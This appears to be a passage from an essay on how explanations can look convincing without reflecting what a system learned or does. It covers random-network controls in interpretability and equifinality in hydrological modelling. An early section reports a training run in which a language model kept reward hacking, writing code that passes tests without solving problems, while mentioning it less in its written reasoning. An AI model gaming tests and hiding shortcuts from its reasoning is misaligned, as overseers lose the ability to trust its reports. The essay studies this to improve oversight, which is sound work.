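The incentives can go wrong even if no one intends to deceive. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg describe the system that produces an explanation and the person who receives it as players in a game. If the system's goal is to convince, it conflicts with the goal of a user who wants to know when not to be convinced. They conclude that the pursuit of plausibility is an ethical issue. The objection is strongest when a system is rewarded for persuading users whether or not its answers are right, because training will then favour whatever persuades them.

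An accident at Google shows that training can also make a model's account of its work stop matching what it did. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read it as an explanation of how the model reached the answer. During training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and models often mention it in their written reasoning. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) present the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

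Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, which was small and not part of any production model, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so a reader who judged by the reasoning would have thought that the model was behaving much better. But features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

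If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features that indicate them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number missing from the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number mentioned in it fell only from about 89 to about 80. On this rough estimate, the whole increase was in shortcuts missing from the reasoning.

This complicates the more hopeful of the two cases that Jin and colleagues describe. Training changed the explanation more than the behaviour, even though Google's model had no separate program to write its explanations, so the penalty acted on the model itself and might have been expected to reduce its shortcuts. Jin and colleagues had assumed that the explanation method stays faithful while the network learns, but nothing in this run enforced that. Almost two-thirds of the shortcuts were still mentioned in the reasoning at the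 end, so reading it remained a good way to find them. But anyone who used it to judge whether shortcuts were becoming rarer would have reached the wrong conclusion.

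## Convincing explanations of untrained networks

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. They searched the scan for places where the signal followed the task, and a type of analysis then in use found some. A typical scan consists of about 130,000 small cubes, each tested separately, so if one inactive cube in a thousand passes by luck, there will be about 130 false alarms. According to Science News' *Trawling the brain*, no active regions remained once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests.

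Everyone knew in advance that the salmon was not judging emotions, so the positive result exposed a fault in the analysis. Interpretability researchers can make a similar check with a random-network control. They apply a method to a network with randomised weights, which has learned nothing, and compare the result with the one from a trained network. If the two results look equally good, looking good is no evidence that the method has found something the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists such failures for feature attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits. The control also supplies a set of cases in which any claim about what the network has learned is certainly false, which the Bayesian calculation lacked.

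### Saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made early and influential use of the control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, testing whether saliency maps depended on what a network had learned. They used a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and drew maps for images such as one of a junco, a small bird. Then they replaced the network's weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until all the weights were random, and redrew the maps along the way. They did the same with smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing.

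The simplest map shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. This map changed substantially when the weights were randomized, as did the map from GradCAM, one of the methods in Kim and colleagues' bird experiments. But guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave practically the same map for the intact network and the random one. A method that combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM failed in the same way.

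Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, and the other, integrated gradients, does something similar. In an image of a handwritten digit, the black background has a brightness of zero, so its score is zero whatever the gradient is. Only the strokes can have other scores, so the map shows a recognisable digit even if the gradients are random. Randomisation does destroy the sign of each score, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the answer. Maps from before and after randomisation remained similar when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, but when they included them, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

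A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. Yet the guided backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer, which would look plausible to anyone judging by eye.

An edge detector, a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness without any network or training, produces pictures strikingly like the maps from the methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues showed that even a random network with a single layer can produce such pictures, because the pattern of active units near an edge differs from the pattern in a uniform area. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would outline the ribs, the heart and any dense patch of haze. A radiologist who expected the network to rely on the haze could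 easily take that outline as confirmation.

Other researchers have since adopted these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects in an image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used weight randomisation as a routine check on a new kind of network, and the network's maps changed a great deal when its weights were randomised.

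*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the weight randomisation test, finding that its outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, the maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation passed the test: it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one. This is a good reason not to dismiss a method for failing on one set of images, but a map that would look the same for a random network still gives no information about the trained one.

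### Patterns in random directions

Researchers found similar problems in language models. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. One hypothesis is that each of these numbers, or coordinates, stands for a concept. To identify the concept, researchers find the sentences that give the coordinate its highest values and look for what they have in common. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website included several questions about the meaning of a song.

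To find out how much such a pattern proves, Bolukbasi and colleagues prepared sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a coordinate, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of all 768 coordinates), or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranking or random.

| Sets of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
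|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a coordinate (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

A finding's strength as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If we treat random directions as examples of coordinates that stand for nothing, the likelihood ratio of finding a pattern is 0.80/0.82, or about 0.98. Someone who thought a coordinate had a 0.30 chance of standing for a concept should still put the chance at about 0.30 after learning that both annotators had found a pattern. The samples are small, but even at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval the ratio would be only about 1.26, which would raise the chance from 0.30 to 0.35.

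A researcher who had compared the coordinates only with random sentences would have found a ratio of 0.80/0.14, or nearly 6, and reached a very different conclusion. But that ratio supports only the weaker claim that the top sentences have more in common than sentences picked at random. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

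BERT was fully trained in this experiment, and only the directions were random, so the result does not show how much BERT had learned about language. It undermines the practice of inferring a concept from a single coordinate, as does Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that the pattern for a coordinate often changed when they drew the sentences from a different source.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many interpretability researchers have since turned from single coordinates to sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to find more meaningful directions. They usually score these autoencoders with a stricter test than whether a label looks right. A language model reads passages that activate a unit and writes a label for it, then uses the label to predict which words in other passages activate the unit.

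Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the intact models and on three random versions of each:

- the model as it was before training began;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, but with the same average and spread as the trained weights;
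- a similar model that kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment at the start of the computation.

They also included a version that received fresh random noise in place of each word. They labelled 100 units per autoencoder and scored the predictions by AUC. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version scored close to chance.

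Some of the labels for random networks sound sophisticated. A unit in a network with all its weights redrawn at random got the label "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Its strongest examples were Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark, so the unit evidently responded to the letters "Stark".

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different words each unit responded to. In random networks, units at every depth mostly responded to one word or a few. In trained networks, units in deeper layers were less tied to particular words, and only trained networks had units that responded to many different words and still matched their labels. The average score for how well units match their labels doesn't show this difference, because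 a unit that responds to a single word is easy to label and gets a high score.

The scores also separated trained from random networks better in small models than in large ones. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work that found a clear separation in a one-layer network, and another study in which autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. The scores often fail to separate trained from random networks, but not always, so a researcher relying on them needs to compare the model in question with a random version of it.

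In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines how active each unit is, and a decoder, which gives each unit a direction. Adding up the directions of the active units, weighted by their activity, should reproduce the language model's internal activity. They compared a fully trained autoencoder with three others. One had its directions fixed at random values, another had its directions kept close to random starting points, and the third had a random encoder, so what each unit responded to was random.

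They used several tests. "Variance explained" measures how well the autoencoder reproduces the model's activity, with the same formula as the NSE of a river model. Probing picks the single most useful unit for a concept, such as the language of a text, and measures how accurately it predicts that concept; guessing would give 0.50. Editing copies some units' values from one word to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris. A perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. These are results for one layer of Gemma 2, a model from Google:

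| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The labels were also nearly as predictive when the directions stayed near random values, with an accuracy of 0.88 against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the units scored above 0.7. Probing does so well partly because of selection, since each autoencoder for this model has 73,728 units and some of them will match almost any concept by chance.

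Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match the trained autoencoder. This slightly overstates their results, because they take the best random version for each test, and no single version did well on all of them. Over 30 comparisons across several layers and models, the trained autoencoder was also significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

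The version that keeps directions near random values is also less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. A direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction that training favours, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68, so the looser limit cannot explain most of the result.

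A further experiment tested whether autoencoders could find the right features in artificial activity made from 3,200 known ones. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth 43%. Reproducing the activity well is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has broken it down correctly.

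Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that the random versions come close on several measures, but add that these versions do worse at controlling a specific behaviour through a few units. Tests of that kind seem more likely to show what training an autoencoder contributes.

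### Turning the control into a test

The comparisons so far have mostly depended on whether two scores are close. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the control into a significance test, and begins with an example of why one is needed. It feeds 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with entirely random weights and looks for signs that the model's internal activity encodes whether each review is positive. Many correlations are statistically significant, partly because so many are tested, as with the salmon. Correcting for the number of tests would remove that problem, but a probe trained on the same activity also predicts sentiment better than chance, and this advantage can persist with more data because it reflects real differences between the sentences.

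The remedy is to compare the trained network with random networks and not with guessing. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how good the explanation is. For a probe, this could be its accuracy on new sentences; for a circuit, how closely it reproduces the network's behaviour.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the statistic.
3. Draw B networks of the same design with random weights, and apply the whole method afresh to each one.
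4. Count how many of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one. Call this number k.
5. Calculate p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

The 1s added to the numerator and denominator count the trained network as part of its own comparison group. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to hold any rank among the B + 1 networks, apart from ties. With B = 20, its chance of ranking first would be 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network matched it, p would be 2/21, or 0.095. With B = 100, p would stay below 0.05 with up to four matches. Drawing more random networks takes fairly little compute because they don't need training.

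A researcher who tests many layers still has to correct for the number of tests. BERT has 12 layers, and the simplest correction is to divide the threshold of 0.05 by 12, which gives 0.0042. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, so no layer could pass. The researcher would need at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each. On the sentiment of film reviews, probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better. The third task used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks in this task kept their trained embeddings, which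 alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model did only slightly better than the random networks, but by the last layers it was about 25 standard deviations above their average, far too many for the difference to be luck.

BERT may still represent sentiment despite these results. Words like "wonderful" and "dreadful" reveal a lot about a review's sentiment, and a random network preserves much of this information. The test measures how much training adds to it, and in this experiment the addition was too small to detect.

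### Choosing what to randomise

Randomising every weight is the most drastic option. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives that leave more of the network intact, and each rules out a different explanation of a good result.

| What is random | What stays the same | What a significant result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | The design and the inputs | Any network of this design would have scored as well |
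| The labels used to train a probe | The network and the inputs | The probe could have fitted any labels |
| Everything after the embeddings | The trained embeddings | The embeddings already contained the information in an equally usable form |
| One block of layers | The rest of the network | The result does not depend on what that block learned |
| The axes of the internal activity, by a rotation | All distances and angles | Any direction would have done as well as the chosen one |

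Shuffling the labels is the standard check in statistics, and the easiest to pass. Given enough sentences, a sentiment probe on a BERT with random weights would pass it, because positive and negative sentences themselves differ. The check protects against a probe that memorises its training data, but it cannot separate what the network learned from what was already in the text.

A rotation is the right comparison for a claim about a particular unit, such as the claim that coordinate 221 stands for questions about songs. The random directions in the BERT study served the same purpose. A rotation doesn't help researchers find out whether a network contains some information, because it mixes all the coordinates but preserves every distance between sentences, so a standard linear probe can adjust its weights and do exactly as well as before. Researchers can also use partly trained networks for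 comparison. If a supposed mechanism for some ability shows up just as clearly before the network has acquired the ability, it is probably not the mechanism.

### What a random network preserves

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but it still does something with its input. Heap and colleagues suggest a simple reason why its activity should be interpretable. Suppose the input x is a combination of a few features out of many, such as the topics in a text. We can write this as x = Dz, where z lists how strongly each feature is present, mostly zeros, and D holds the direction of each feature. If a layer multiplies x by a matrix W of random weights, the result is

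Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The features have new directions, WD, but z is unchanged, so an autoencoder may still be able to find the same features. Real networks also have more complicated steps. In experiments with small random networks, these steps seemed to preserve the structure and sometimes sharpen it, though Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

The best objection to the control is that an explanation of a random network may be true. If an autoencoder finds a unit that responds to "small", and the unit is labeled that way, the label is accurate whether or not the network was trained. The control therefore measures how often explanations look right when there is nothing learned to explain, which is not a direct measure of how often false explanations look right. It does not undermine the claim that a unit responds to "small", but a researcher who claims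 that the network has learned the concept of size needs evidence that a random network would not also provide.

The activity of an untrained network will usually also differ between chest X-rays with and without a hospital's label in the corner, so a probe could probably use it to identify the hospital. The probe's answers would be correct, but they would not show that any network had learned to recognise hospitals.

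Another objection is that a method can look useless in the control when it isn't. Integrated gradients gave similar-looking maps for trained and random networks, but the signs of the scores were completely different. Units from trained and random Pythia models had similar average scores but responded to different kinds of text. In the geography task, the trained network's accuracy differed only slightly from that of the random networks but was far outside their range. It is better to find a statistic that separates trained from random networks, and report the size of the difference, than to abandon these methods because their outputs look the same by eye. In the sentiment example, this means reporting the gain over random networks instead of the gain over guessing.

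Passing the control, however, proves little. A program that printed a network's weights as a grey picture would pass, because the picture would change completely with the weights, but it would explain nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this kind of correction "a low bar", mainly because several incompatible explanations of the same trained network may all clear it. A low p-value also doesn't show that the network uses what the method has found. For example, a probe might read signs of pneumonia much more easily from a network trained on X-rays from two hospitals than from any random network, even if the trained network bases most of its diagnoses on which hospital the X-ray came from.

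## Right answers for the wrong reasons in hydrology

Comparison with random networks can expose an explanation that does not depend on what a network learned. Hydrologists have argued for decades over a problem that such a comparison would not detect. A model carefully fitted to real measurements can reproduce them well and still misrepresent how water moves through the catchment. James Kirchner gave the argument its slogan in the title of a 2006 paper, *Getting the Right Answers for the Right Reasons*. He called overparameterised models, which have more adjustable parameters than the data can determine, "mathematical marionettes", because a modeller can make them match the measured flow even if their assumptions about the catchment are wrong.

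Kirchner cites evidence that ordinary records of rainfall and flow contain enough information to fix only about four free parameters. Ten years of daily flow amount to some 3,650 measurements, but most of them repeat one another, because a river tends to rise after rain and fall again in much the same way each time. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, notes that a simple linear formula often approximates this response surprisingly well. Once a model's predicted flow rises and falls at the right speed, further measurements of flow add little information about the model's other parameters.

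### Two models with the same flow

A made-up catchment with two stores of water shows how wrong a model can be even when its flow is exactly right. Rain enters the upper store, which drains into the lower store, and the lower store drains into the river. Each day, a store releases its contents divided by a constant k, so a store with k = 20 days that holds 100 mm releases 5 mm a day. (Hydrologists express water as a depth spread over the whole catchment.) Model A has k = 2 days for the upper store and 20 days for the lower one. Model B has these values swapped.

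If 1 mm of rain falls on the empty stores, the upper store releases e^(−t/k₁)/k₁ after t days. The lower store delays each portion of this water again, and adding up all the portions gives the flow in the river:

flow(t) = (e^(−t/k₁) − e^(−t/k₂)) / (k₁ − k₂)

Swapping k₁ and k₂ changes the sign of both the numerator and the denominator, so the result stays the same. Both models therefore have the response (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/2))/18. Any rainfall record is a series of such pulses, and in these models the responses add up, so if both models start empty, their flows are identical for any rainfall. The table shows both models after an 18 mm storm, with the water in each store in millimetres.

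| Days after the storm | Flow in both models (mm a day) | A, upper | A, lower | B, upper | B, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 17.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.5 | 13.9 | 14.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 0.7 |

On day five, most of the remaining water is in A's lower store and B's upper store. Under steady rain of 5 mm a day, each store fills until it releases 5 mm a day, so A holds 10 mm in its upper store and 100 mm in its lower store, and B holds the reverse. A longer flow record would not help to choose between A and B. Neither would measuring all the water in the catchment, because A and B always hold the same total.

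Many hydrologists would choose A anyway, because they expect soil to drain quickly and groundwater slowly. That expectation comes from experience with other catchments and deserves some weight. But a catchment with deep, slow-draining soil over heavily fractured rock could work like B, and A would then be wrong despite seeming more plausible.

At least three kinds of evidence would settle the matter. The most direct is a measurement of the upper store, which under steady rain holds ten times as much water in B as in A. Comparing a real measurement with a model is harder, because a model's soil moisture is usually an average over a large area, whereas a soil sample covers a few centimetres. The measured and simulated quantities share a name but are not the same, which Beven calls the incommensurability problem. A tenfold difference would probably still be detectable, but a 10% difference might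 not be.

Another way to tell the models apart is to inject 10 mm of water into the lower store. The extra flow starts at 10/20, or 0.5 mm a day, in A and at 10/2, or 5 mm a day, in B. B's extra flow fades much faster, so the two curves cross after about five days, and measuring the river only on day five would give roughly 0.4 mm a day of extra flow under either model. Adding the water to the upper store would not help, because it would have the same effect as more rain.

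The third way is to wait for unusual weather. Suppose that in both models the upper store overflows straight into the river once it holds 150 mm, and that steady rain doubles from 5 to 10 mm a day. The upper store in A rises only from 10 to 20 mm, while the one in B would rise to 200 mm but reaches the limit after about 14 days. Until then the two models give identical river flows, which climb to about 7.2 mm a day. When B's upper store starts to overflow, its river flow jumps to 9.7 mm a day. Both flows eventually settle at 10 mm a day, because all the rain has to leave, so they differ only during the change.

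### Equifinality in real catchments

Beven borrowed the word equifinality from general systems theory and the study of landforms, where quite different histories can produce similar hills or valleys. In hydrology, it means that different models, as well as different parameter sets within one model, can fit the data well. Beven argues that this is a permanent feature of environmental modelling, though the usual view treated it as a practical difficulty in finding the one best model. He argues that even a perfect set of equations would have many good fits, because the measurements of rain and flow that modellers use to set its parameters contain errors.

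He also says that a catchment's dominant response, meaning how quickly flow rises and falls after rain, may be easy to identify, but that it remains ambiguous which of several process descriptions produces that response. Likewise, we can identify the two stores' speeds of 2 and 20 days from flow, but not which store has which speed.

Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties can be almost as troublesome. Khatami, Peel and colleagues (2019), in *Equifinality and Flux Mapping*, studied a model called SIMHYD, which has seven parameters and sends water to the river by three routes: rain that runs off because it falls faster than the ground can absorb it; water that moves through the upper soil or runs off saturated ground; and baseflow, the slow supply from groundwater. They started from 222 Australian catchments with little human disturbance and kept the 53 where the model could reach an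 NSE of at least 0.75. For each catchment they tried a million parameter sets, and then looked at how the best-scoring sets divided the flow among the three routes. These are five of the catchments:

| Catchment | Best NSE | Parameter sets within 5% of the best | How those sets produced the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dombakup Brook | 0.75 | 252 | Almost entirely baseflow |
| Albert River | 0.75 | 592 | Baseflow anywhere from 45% to 90% |
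| Bremer River | 0.78 | 3,644 | From nearly 95% soil and saturated-ground water to nearly 80% baseflow |
| Kandanga Creek | 0.75 | 1,270 | A moderately wide range for all three routes |
| Carmila Creek | 0.81 | 69,090 | Almost any combination |

Carmila Creek has the highest score and the least certain explanation. Even among the 287 parameter sets within 1% of its best score, the mixtures of routes covered about a quarter of all possible mixtures. Dombakup Brook had a similar number of acceptable sets, 252, but nearly all of them gave similar mixtures. Neither the score nor the number of good fits therefore shows how well the flow record determines the routes, so it is necessary to examine the routes themselves. Khatami and colleagues point out that comparing mixtures also understates the differences between simulations, because two simulations can send the same total volume down each route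 at different times.

The agreement at Dombakup Brook is encouraging, but it is only among versions of one model. A model with a different structure might match the same flow by simulating different processes. Khatami and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Grayson and others in which a single flow record was equally consistent with two runoff mechanisms, one where rain falls faster than the soil can absorb it and one where the soil is already saturated.

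They also describe an experiment in which Ebel and Loague (2006) simulated a small experimental catchment under five different assumptions about its soil and initial wetness. The NSE for flow ranged from 0.66 to 0.82. Ebel and Loague then compared the simulated water pressure in the ground with measurements at three locations. Four of the five versions had negative scores there, worse than always predicting the mean. The exception scored 0.76 for flow, so choosing the version with the highest flow score would have meant choosing one that simulated water pressure poorly.

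### GLUE, a method that keeps many models

In *Prophecy, reality and uncertainty in distributed hydrological modelling* (1993), Beven described the use of detailed catchment models as "more an exercise in prophecy than prediction". His remedy was to stop looking for a single best model. Beven and Binley (1992), in *The future of distributed models*, had already set out a procedure for this, Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE):

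1. Choose a model, or several, and a range of possible values for each parameter. Draw a large number of parameter sets from those ranges, usually at random.
2. Run the model with every set and score the simulated flow against the observed flow.
3. Reject every set that scores below a chosen threshold. Those that remain are called "behavioural".
4. Give each behavioural set a weight in proportion to its score, so that the weights add up to 1.
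5. Make predictions with all the behavioural sets, and report the weighted range of results. Repeat the scoring when new observations arrive.

Suppose the real catchment works like model A, and a gauge records its flow 1, 5, 10 and 20 days after the 18 mm storm. The table shows how five parameter sets would fare with a threshold of 0.7. The last column gives the water each would hold in its upper store under steady rain of 5 mm a day.

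| k, upper store (days) | k, lower store (days) | NSE | Weight | Upper store (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 100 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 15 |
| 18 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 90 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.18 | rejected | – |

The four surviving sets give nearly the same results for the river but completely different ones for the soil. Their weighted average for the upper store is 54 mm, which is far from all four values, so a modeller who reported only the average would hide the most important result, which is how much the soil values differ. Beven's *Towards a coherent philosophy for modelling the environment* allows that the acceptable models for a place may form several separate clusters, each with its own interpretation of how the catchment works.

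The obvious weakness is the threshold. Performance usually declines gradually from the best parameter sets to the worst, with no natural cutoff, and in one early application of a similar method the modellers simply accepted the top 30%. In his 2005 manifesto, Beven proposes setting limits of acceptability in advance for every observation, based on how wrong the measurement might be. If the gauge reads 5 and the limits are 4 and 7, a model that simulates 3.9 is rejected, however well it performs on other days. Inside the limits, the weight could fall linearly from 1 at the observed value to 0 at either limit, so a simulated flow of 6 would get a weight of 0.5.

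Sometimes every model fails. Researchers who modelled algae in Lake Veluwe, in the Netherlands, had to widen their limits by 50% before any version of their simplest model passed. Beven sees such failures as an opportunity, since modellers may learn more when they have to reject everything they tried. But a correct model can also fail, because it will produce the wrong flow if it is given the wrong rainfall. The limits therefore have to allow for errors in the inputs, and nobody has a general method for working out by how much.

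Beven's earliest geophysical example of this approach is Frank Press's 1968 study of the Earth's interior. Press generated five million random models of how density and the speed of seismic waves change with depth. He tested them against the Earth's mass and moment of inertia, the travel times of the waves, and 97 periods at which the whole planet vibrates. Six models passed every test, and the standard model of the day failed. Press then discarded three of the six as implausible, because their density hardly changed in the deep mantle. He considered one more constraint that might have left a single model, but he called it reasonable but "not founded in either theory or experiment". Press used plausibility only to choose among models that had already passed demanding tests, and he told his readers where he had used it.

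### Whether GLUE is statistically coherent

Statisticians objected to GLUE because its weights are not proper probabilities. In 2006, Pietro Mantovan and Ezio Todini called the method incoherent, which in Bayesian statistics means that its conclusions break the rules for combining evidence. One such rule is that the conclusions should be the same whether data arrive all at once or in batches. For example, if two parameter sets score 0.8 and 0.6 in each of two similar years, weighting them by their score over the whole period favours the better set by 1.33 to 1, but multiplying the weights from the separate years favours it by 1.78 to 1.

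Martina and Mantovan (2007) complain that GLUE fails to extract information efficiently from the observations. The size of the loss depends on what one assumes about errors. If the errors on different days are independent and follow a normal distribution with constant variance, the likelihood of a parameter set is proportional to the variance of its errors raised to the power −T/2, where T is the number of days. Suppose two sets have NSE scores of 0.802 and 0.800 over 1,000 days. The error variance of the first is 1% smaller, so its likelihood is (0.200/0.198)^500, or about 150, times greater. Over ten years with the same scores, it would be about 90 million times greater. If GLUE weighted the sets by their NSE, it would give them almost equal weight.

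Beven answers that the assumptions create most of this certainty. Errors in simulated flow persist from day to day, grow during floods and change character between wet and dry periods, so 1,000 days provide far fewer than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. The best-scoring parameter set also tends to change with the calibration period, which should not happen if a likelihood ratio of 90 million reflected the real strength of the evidence. *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?* (Beven, Smith and Freer, 2008) adds that the formal Bayesian method is a special case of GLUE that requires very strong assumptions about the errors.

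That reply defends GLUE against the charge that it ignores statistics, but it doesn't turn informal weights into probabilities. A GLUE range is best read as the spread of the models that passed, given someone's choice of limits. The critics also fairly point out that modellers could describe persistent or changing errors in a more elaborate formal model instead of abandoning formal models. Beven accepts this but worries that the extra error terms will compensate for mistakes in the hydrology. The dispute makes no difference for models A and B, because they have the same errors as each other on every day of any flow record, so their likelihoods are equal however a statistician calculates them.

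### Why sensible equations did not protect modellers

Many hydrologists tried to rule out absurd explanations before calibration by building models from physics. They divided the catchment into a grid and applied the conservation of mass and the known laws of flow to every square. But conservation of mass doesn't rule out either of the two-store models, because both satisfy it perfectly. A law of this kind requires all the water to go somewhere, while the parameters determine where.

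Hydrologists cannot measure these parameters everywhere, and a measurement at one point does not give the right value for a whole grid square. They therefore calibrate "effective" parameters, single values that make the model reproduce the behavior of the whole square. Suppose half of a square has soil that can absorb 50 mm of rain before the rest runs off, and the other half can absorb 150 mm. If 100 mm falls on dry ground, 50 mm runs off the first half and nothing runs off the second, an average of 25 mm. A model using the average capacity, 100 mm, would predict no runoff. Calibration would give an effective capacity of 75 mm, which reproduces the 25 mm of runoff even though no soil in the square has that capacity. In a 200 mm storm, the real runoff would average 100 mm, but the calibrated model would predict 125 mm.

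A hydrologist could easily read 75 mm as a finding about the soil, because the equation in this example is reasonable and the parameter has a physical name. Beven argues in *Towards a coherent philosophy for modelling the environment* that greater realism can make equifinality worse. Each process a modeller adds brings new parameters, usually without new measurements to determine them. A perfect model, if anyone could write one, would probably have an enormous number of parameters and would face the same problem in every real catchment.

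Beven's account of pesticides in soil shows how long a physically sensible explanation can last. The standard equation combined the average movement of water with mixing, and researchers added terms for how some chemicals cling to soil particles. It worked well in laboratory columns packed with uniform soil. It predicted that strongly clinging pesticides would stay near the surface, and field samples seemed to confirm this, because concentrations fell rapidly with depth. Then researchers found the same pesticides in field drains, streams and groundwater. Natural soil contains cracks and channels through which a little of the chemical can travel deep very quickly during a storm. The equation used an average speed and left out these paths, and few people had sampled often enough during storms to notice.

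The soil samples in this case were evidence from inside the system, not just a match to the output. They were misleading because they showed where most of the pesticide was, while the contamination came from the small amount that had escaped. Experiments at Rothamsted, an English agricultural station, had already revealed the missing process, flow through such channels, in 1882.

### The dispute over the word "validation"

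By the early 1990s, governments were relying on groundwater models for decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste, and regulators wanted proof that the models were sound. To provide it, modellers often compared simulations with observations and declared the model "validated". In *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (1992), Konikow and Bredehoeft used three American case histories to argue that calibration gives no unique solution and that validation is "a futile objective". They wanted hydrologists to speak of testing, evaluation or history matching instead of validation. In *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), the United States Geological Survey told its staff to adopt these terms, though it admitted that changing the words would not alter how much confidence a model deserved.

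Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues replied that the critics had gone too far. They argued that nobody seriously doubts that water is conserved, or that Darcy's law, which relates groundwater flow to differences in pressure, holds in nearly every application. The geometry of the rock and the values of the parameters remain uncertain, so it makes sense to test a model on data that nobody used to calibrate it. Passing such a test increases confidence in the model without proving anything. Konikow and Bredehoeft accepted that checking old predictions some years later is useful, but they stood by their main concern. Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) explain in *Ground-water models* that the public hears "valid" as "correct", whatever caveats the experts attach.

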